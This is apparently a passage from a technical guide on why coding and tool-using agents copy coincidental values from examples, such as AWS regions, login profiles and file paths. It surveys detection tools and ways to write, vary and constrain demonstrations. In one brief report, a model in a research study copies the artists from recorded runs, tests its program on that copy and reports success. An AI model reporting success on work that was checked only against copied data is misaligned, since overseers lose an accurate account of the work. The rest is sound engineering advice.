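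The researchers tested StateMirror on 2,508 actions from failed runs of four coding agents. Human annotators had labelled 1,401 of these actions as relying on something that wasn't there. StateMirror caught 1,011 of them, a recall of 72%, and raised 64 false alarms, so 94% of its warnings were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two percentages, was 0.82, compared with 0.60 for the best of three language models acting as judges. A typical check took 1.5 milliseconds and used no tokens, while the judges typically took 15 to 18 seconds. Recall fell to 53% on runs where the agent eventually solved the task, partly because more of the errors in those runs depended on what happened while the code was running.

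In a test with 100 faulty actions, agents corrected 95 after being warned. On 79 tasks where StateMirror had found a problem, blocking the faulty action reduced the agent's working time by 16% and its token use by 12%. The agents solved 48 of the tasks with or without blocking.

A check like this catches copied values that would have caused an error anyway, but it misses those that succeed, which do the most harm. It could have caught the placeholder `some/dir/` that ATheorell reported, provided that no such directory existed, and it would catch a copied `/srv/acme/` path on a machine without that folder. But a StateMirror for cloud commands would accept ap-southeast-2, because it is a real AWS region. The check would also miss `deploy-admin` on a machine that has that profile, and a copied path to an existing file that the agent is about to overwrite.

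### Drawing attention to the tool's definition

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, look for problems inside the model instead of in the call. They study conflicts between the tools a model tends to call and the tools it has. To measure this tendency, they removed the list of tools and asked for a call ten times. Each of the six models named its most common choice in 61% to 78% of attempts on average. This resembles the no-demonstration condition of the swap test, but it removes the tools instead of the examples.

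The researchers then took about 1,000 tasks and made six versions of the tools for each, for instance by renaming the correct tool or its arguments. When the tool name changed, Llama-3.1-8B chose a wrong or non-existent tool 50% of the time, up from 23%. Five existing remedies reduced errors on the original tools by an average of 8 points but added a combined 13.5 points across the other five versions. The researchers call this hallucination escape. This result is a reason to test any remedy for carry-over on several sets of demonstrations, because a fix that works for Sydney might only replace that habit with another.

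The paper's own remedy, EscapeGuard, checks the model's internal activity for signs of a conflict. It detects conflicts over which tool to choose with about 86% accuracy. When it finds a conflict, it strengthens the model's attention to the current tool definitions. With the renamed tools, this reduced Llama's error rate from 50% to 9%. The method increases response time by 4% to 6% and requires access to the model's internals.

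Across six models, it reduced the average rate of wrong argument values by less than one percentage point, but reduced the rate of made-up argument names by 1.3 to 6.9 points. A model's expectations also predicted wrong values only weakly.

This method would probably miss a copied region too. The tool's definition can show that the region is optional or what form it takes, but not that Birch's invoices belong in Frankfurt. Stronger attention to the definition might even make copying more likely if the definition contains sample values, such as the two American regions in the AWS tool's description on docs.rs.

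## How should examples be written?

Deleting the demonstrations would stop an agent from copying them, but the agent would also lose what it learns from them. Anthropic's November 2025 post *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that sample inputs raised accuracy on complex tool arguments from 72% to 90% in the company's own tests. The post doesn't describe the tasks or name the models, so it is hard to know how far the result generalises.

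Examples help because a tool's schema, the formal list of its arguments and their types, usually omits many details about how to use them. A schema may define a due date as text without showing whether to write `2024-11-06` or `Nov 6, 2024`. It can mark an argument as optional without showing when to fill it in.

Older tests, on models that are now outdated, suggest that the gain depends heavily on the model. LangChain's *Few-shot prompting to improve tool-calling performance* (2024) describes two experiments by the company, which makes software for building agents. In one, models had to choose which collections of documents to search. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 16% without examples and 52% with three examples that resembled the question. In the other, models did arithmetic with tools that gave unusual answers. The addition tool, for example, returned 1.2 more than the true sum. Claude 3 Haiku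 went from 11% to 75% with three examples, and three usually worked about as well as nine. OpenAI's models gained much less, if anything.

In the search experiment, examples that resembled the question worked better than a fixed set of three. But choosing examples by similarity also makes them more likely to share details, as it does with an agent's saved runs.

### Checking the columns

A developer can look for coincidental regularities before an agent sees the examples. They can make a table with a row for each demonstration and a column for each argument, including optional arguments that some demonstrations leave blank. They can then look for columns in which every filled cell has the same value, or values with a common part such as a prefix. The shared detail is a convention if documentation or policy requires it, and if the developer finds no such requirement, they can treat it as a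 coincidence.

Anthropic's post includes a good set to practise on. Its sample tool creates support tickets and requires only a title. The three sample inputs look like this, with some arguments combined to save space:

| Title | Priority | Labels | Reporter | Contact | Due date | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login page returns 500 error | critical | bug, authentication, production | USR-12345, Jane Smith | jane@acme.com, +1-555-0123 | 2024-11-06 | level 2, notify manager, 4 hours |
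| Add dark mode support | | feature-request, ui | USR-67890, Alex Chen | | | |
| Update API documentation | | | | | | |

According to Anthropic, Claude learns from these samples that user IDs begin with "USR-", dates put the year first, and labels use lower-case words joined by hyphens. The samples are meant to teach these conventions.

The schema only requires text, so the telephone number doesn't have to be a US one, and the +1 would be wrong for users elsewhere. The sample also has only seven digits after the +1, while US numbers have ten, so an agent that copied its format exactly would drop the area code.

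Several other details are easy to overlook because they appear only once. The year 2024 and the email domain are coincidences, although the date format is not. *DecodingTrust* found that GPT-4 sometimes copied an email domain from a single example. The only example with an escalation also notifies a manager, so an agent that copies this detail will message a manager about every escalated ticket.

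It also helps to compare columns. The priority, contact details, due date and escalation all appear in the same row and nowhere else. Anthropic interprets this as a rule that critical bugs need full contact details and an escalation. But the samples fit equally well with a rule that every ticket with a due date needs an escalation, or that every problem in production does. A fourth sample could separate these rules, for instance a low-priority request with a due date and no escalation.

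Software can do part of this check. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) describes a system that turns records of an agent's past runs into a reusable workflow. It classifies each argument as a constant, a value from the user, a copy of an earlier result, a transformation of one, or a decision that still needs a language model. A constant stays the same across the runs and doesn't come from the request, so `ap-southeast-2` in the Acme commands and a prefix that the security team requires are both constants. The software can find these values, but someone who knows Acme has to explain why each one stays the same.

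### Varying the values

The simplest fix is to vary the values in a coincidental column. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, offer the clearest evidence that variation matters. They gave a language model records of an agent's successful runs and had it write a program for the same kind of task. The tasks came from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. A typical task was to move the wake-up alarm 40 minutes earlier and disable the other alarms. The table shows how many of ten new cases each program solved.

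| Task | Program from one run | Program from three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Follow popular artists in a genre | 10 | 10 |
| Move one alarm and disable the others | 4 | 10 |
| Remove songs by release year | 2 | 10 |

The model saw only one type of alarm, one direction and one way of comparing years in a single run, and it hard-coded all three into the program. The researchers explain that a single run doesn't show that these details can vary.

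Three runs were enough here because the important details happened to differ among them. García-Carrasco and colleagues point out that a detail that stayed the same in the first three runs could still cause failures after ten. Acme's three commands all use the same region, so they are no better than one command for showing whether the region can change.

The researchers also ran a test that resembles imitating examples in a prompt more closely than writing a program does. They put all 14 to 17 runs of a task into one prompt and had a model write code for each new case. The model solved all 30 cases. They didn't repeat the test with runs that shared a coincidental value, so it shows that varied examples can work but not how much the variation contributed.

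Varied values can also teach the wrong thing. Suppose Acme's developer changes the three regions to Sydney, Ireland and Canada without showing why they differ. The agent may conclude that any of the three will do, or that reports go to Sydney, websites to Ireland and backups to Canada, because the region now changes with the type of file. The demonstrations need to show what the region depends on, such as the configuration, and include at least two tasks with the same type of file but different regions.

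Even then, variation may not be enough. In Si and colleagues' experiment, eight contradictory demonstrations barely weakened one strong preference. Changing only the format of the examples, as Manus did, leaves the same region in all of them. Varying login profiles is also a poor choice, since the agent could copy any profile added to the prompt.

### Placeholders and variables

A demonstration can use placeholders instead of several real values. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had a model turn an agent's past runs into short routines and replace the details of each task with named variables, so "dry cat food" became `{product-name}`. Newer systems do the same. *ExpHarness* (2026) prompts for "descriptive {placeholder} names" in place of task-specific values, and *MAGNET* (2026) stores steps in memory with markers such as `[AppName]`.

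The evidence that this reduces copying is modest. On Mind2Web, a set of recorded tasks on real websites, GPT-3.5 chose the right part of the page 39% of the time with the routines and 34% with an older method that showed it complete examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that complete examples bias an agent towards buttons and links like the ones it has just seen. But the routines were also shorter and more reusable, which could explain the difference.

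A closer comparison, using GPT-4, tested routines with variables against routines that simple rules had extracted without replacing any values. On Mind2Web, the agent got 45.1% of steps right with variables and 43.4% without. On WebArena, which tests agents on working copies of websites, there was no real difference: the agent completed 35.5% of tasks with variables and 35.6% without. The two sets of routines also differed in length, so even the small gain on Mind2Web may not come from the variables.

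An agent can copy a placeholder literally, as happened with `some/dir/` in the coding tool that ATheorell repaired. That placeholder was a bad choice because it is a valid path. `<REGION>` is safer because a command that contains it will fail and someone will notice. `BUCKET_NAME` is likewise safer than `example-bucket`, because AWS doesn't allow capital letters in bucket names, while `example-bucket` could belong to somebody.

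Anthropic instead recommends realistic sample inputs, such as real city names and plausible prices, over fillers like "string" or "value". Its system also rejects any sample input that doesn't fit the tool's schema, so a developer can't write `<REGION>` there if the schema allows only real regions. Realistic data probably teaches formats better, but if the agent copies it by mistake, the call is more likely to succeed. That is worse for an argument like the region, because the error may go unnoticed. A reasonable compromise is to use impossible values where a copied value could do serious harm without anyone noticing, and realistic values elsewhere.

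A placeholder doesn't remove every habit, either. An agent that sees `--region <REGION>` three times may still learn to include the flag every time.

### Which constants have to stay?

Replacing every constant with a variable would also remove the conventions. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, dealt with this problem more than fifty years ago. Their robot could save a plan and reuse it later. To fetch a box from the next room, it made this plan:

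```
GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2)
PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1)
```

In one plan, a robot goes through door D1 from room R1 to room R2, then pushes BOX1 back through the same door into R1. The plan is hardly worth saving unless it also works for other doors, rooms and boxes. But if the only available pushing action could only move boxes from R2 to R1, the robot would have to end its first move in R2, and replacing R2 with a variable would let it go to the wrong room.

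Fikes and colleagues solved this in three steps:

1. Replace every constant with a new variable, and use a different variable each time the same constant appears.
2. Go through the proof that each action is possible at its point in the plan.
3. Restore only the constants and matches that the proof needs.

For the box, this gives a more general plan:

```
GOTHRU(d1, r1, r2)
PUSHTHRU(b, d2, r2, r3)
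```

The robot had started in the room where it delivered the box, but the plan didn't depend on this, so R1 became two variables, r1 and r3. But the robot had to be in the same room as the box before it could push it, so r2 appears in both lines.

This is the same as the column check, except that it uses a proof instead of the developer's judgement. The robot's designers could use a proof because they had written down exactly what each action required. Acme's developer has to rely on AWS's documentation and the company's policies, which may be incomplete.

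The researchers also had the opposite problem of variables that were too free. A general plan for pushing two boxes to two places could use the same box for both, so its predicted result would be one box in two places at once. They added a condition to prevent this. Similarly, a developer who varies the profile and the bucket separately may write an example in which the profile can't access the bucket.

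### Stating where each value comes from

Examples show which values an agent used, but often not where it got them. García-Carrasco and colleagues had their model write programs from the same runs three times, and the programs required a different set of inputs each time. All three sets were consistent with the records, which mixed values the agent had received with values it had looked up. In another early attempt, the model copied the artists it had seen in the runs, tested its program on that copy and reported success.

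The researchers fixed both problems with written rules. One listed the information each program would receive, and the other required programs to read everything else from the live system. Acme's developer could add a similar rule for each argument, such as "Leave out the region unless the request names one."

Such a line should help an agent whose model was trained to follow instructions, although Si and colleagues found that instructions sometimes failed even with such a model. Adding the reason may make the line more useful. Anthropic advises developers to explain why an instruction matters because Claude can generalise from the explanation. An agent that knows buckets should follow the machine's configuration could apply the same idea when it writes a script.

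A demonstration can also show the agent looking up a value. In *Experience Rot*, far more agents checked their own work when Xu and colleagues added a checking step to an earlier task. But an agent can also copy the result of the lookup, just as the calendar assistant on OpenAI's forum reused an old date. Showing two lookups with different results should make it clearer that the agent has to run its own.

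Sometimes there is nothing to look up, and the agent should ask. El Yadouni and Li's system refused to build a workflow involving Spotify and the to-do app Todoist because the records left it unclear how to carry out an irreversible step. Its workflow for requesting money through Venmo passed 15 of 21 tests on runs it had not seen. When a case needed a branch that was missing from the earlier runs, that workflow handed the task back instead of guessing. An agent should be similarly careful when creating a bucket, because AWS doesn't allow its region to be changed later. But if every demonstration ended with a question, the agent would probably learn to ask about everything, so the set should also include a request that is clear enough to carry out.

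### Taking the choice away from the model

With all of these repairs, the model still writes the value and can get it wrong. It is usually better to have ordinary code choose regions and credentials. Acme could give its agent a tool that accepts only a bucket name, so the agent couldn't pass a profile such as `deploy-admin`. The tool's code would read the region from the configuration and use a login with limited permissions.

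El Yadouni and Li propose something similar, in which the system fixes each user's team, settings and credentials when it sets up the workflow, but their experiments didn't test this part. García-Carrasco and colleagues tested programs that take over nearly the whole task and call a model only for a few choices. Using all the recorded runs, these programs solved 30 of 30 new cases, compared with 29 for the agent, and the typical run cost 98 times less. Building a program paid for itself after 31 to 50 runs.

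Fixed routines and restricted tools are less flexible. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, a fixed routine for booking flights could type in "New York" but couldn't handle the list of nearby airports that then appeared. Similarly, an Acme tool with no region argument can't help a colleague who actually wants a bucket in Sydney.

A less drastic option is to keep the argument but limit it to a list of valid values. The sample tool in Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, for example, accepts only Celsius or Fahrenheit as its unit.

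*The Semantic Training Gap* tested such limits on a factory-data agent running Qwen3-32B, using 72 questions about six industries. When the model could write any text as an identifier, it invented 31 of the 72 identifiers (43%) and got 14 answers right. When it had to choose from a list that came with information about each item, it invented none and got all 72 answers right.

The paper is unclear about the other failures. A table lists 27 empty results in addition to the 31 invented identifiers, while the text counts the same 27 among the 31. The experiment also changed two things at once, because the list came with information about what each identifier meant. The paper acknowledges that the list alone would probably have prevented most of the invented identifiers. The experiment didn't test whether a few examples with valid identifiers would have worked just as well.

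A list of allowed values prevents invented values much better than it prevents copied ones. S4 is the bonding station in the aircraft factory and the tablet press in the drug factory. If an agent in the drug factory copied S4 from an aircraft example, the tool would accept it because S4 is on the list. A tool that checks against a list of AWS regions would likewise accept Sydney if an agent copied it from an example.

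The list has to reflect the task as well as the tool. García-Carrasco and colleagues' program for following artists first reads which genres exist, then has a model choose one. Acme's code could look up where a customer's contract allows storage and offer only those regions. For Birch, the list might contain Frankfurt and Ireland. The agent could still choose the less suitable one, but it couldn't choose Sydney.

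### How the advice has changed

An older version of Anthropic's documentation told developers to "prioritize descriptions over examples". The current version still puts descriptions first and suggests at least three or four sentences for each tool, but it also recommends sample inputs for tools with complicated or format-sensitive arguments. Putting descriptions first helps with carry-over because only a description can explain where a value such as a region comes from.

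Anthropic recommends one to five sample inputs per tool, with some that fill every argument and some that fill only the required ones. It also advises developers to leave out samples when the schema makes the correct usage obvious. Another reason to leave them out is that every unnecessary sample adds details the agent might copy.

Anthropic's weather samples show how hard it is to write good examples. They pair San Francisco with Fahrenheit, Tokyo with Celsius, and New York with no unit. This variation is much better than using Fahrenheit every time, but the samples don't show whether the unit should follow the city or the user. An American who asks about Tokyo, for example, may want Fahrenheit.

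The evidence on where to put examples is mixed. LangChain found that examples usually worked better as earlier messages in a conversation than as text in the instructions, though the difference depended on the model. But the calendar assistant and the Discourse moderator both had examples in the conversation format, and both may have mistaken them for real events. Anthropic recommends putting examples inside labelled tags so that Claude can tell them apart from instructions. A developer who uses the conversation format should at least check that the agent doesn't treat the sample results as current facts.

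### Repairing the bucket example

The column check reveals five regularities in the three Acme commands. The fifth is a missing step, which the developer would notice only by looking beyond the commands' arguments.

| Shared detail | Reason for it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney region | The developer was working on the Sydney systems | Leave it out unless the request names a region |
| `deploy-admin` profile | It was the developer's login | Set the credentials in code |
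| Paths under `/srv/acme/` | The files were on the developer's machine | Take the path from the request |
| `acme-prod-` prefix | None, unless the security team requires it | Drop it, or state the rule |
| No look at the configuration | The developer already knew the region | Show the check |

If the security team doesn't require the prefix, the new prompt could look like this:

```
Leave out --region unless the request names a region, so that
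new buckets use the configured region. Never use --profile.
Take file paths from the request. If the configured region
doesn't suit the customer, ask before creating the bucket.
```

# Upload /home/ana/june.csv to Alder's reports bucket
aws s3 cp /home/ana/june.csv s3://alder-reports/

# Create a bucket in Ireland for Hazel's scans
aws s3 mb s3://hazel-scans --region eu-west-1

# Create a bucket for contracts with Maple, a customer in Canada
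aws configure list    # shows ca-central-1 (Canada)
aws s3 mb s3://maple-contracts

# Create a bucket for Cedar, a customer in Brazil
aws configure list    # shows us-west-2 (Oregon)
# Ask which region to use. Don't create the bucket yet.
```

The region flag now appears only where the request requires it. The two configuration checks return different regions and lead to different actions, so the agent has a reason to read the result of its own check. For the Birch invoices, it should check the configuration, find that the region is Frankfurt and run `aws s3 mb s3://birch-invoices`.

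The new examples have their own pattern. Every bucket name is a customer's name, a hyphen and a word for the contents. Acme should decide whether it wants that pattern before the agent adopts it.

The developer should also enforce the two most important rules in code. A copied `--region` flag would override even a correct region in the configuration, so a small program between the agent and AWS could reject any `--region` flag that doesn't match a region named in the request. It could also reject every `--profile` flag. The agent's own login should have only the permissions it needs for customers' buckets.

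If the agent has a memory, Acme also has to remove the Sydney region from the saved runs for Birch, Linden and Rowan, because the new prompt won't change those runs. Acme can then run the swap test on the new prompt by changing Ireland to another region in the second example, once with the memory and once without it.
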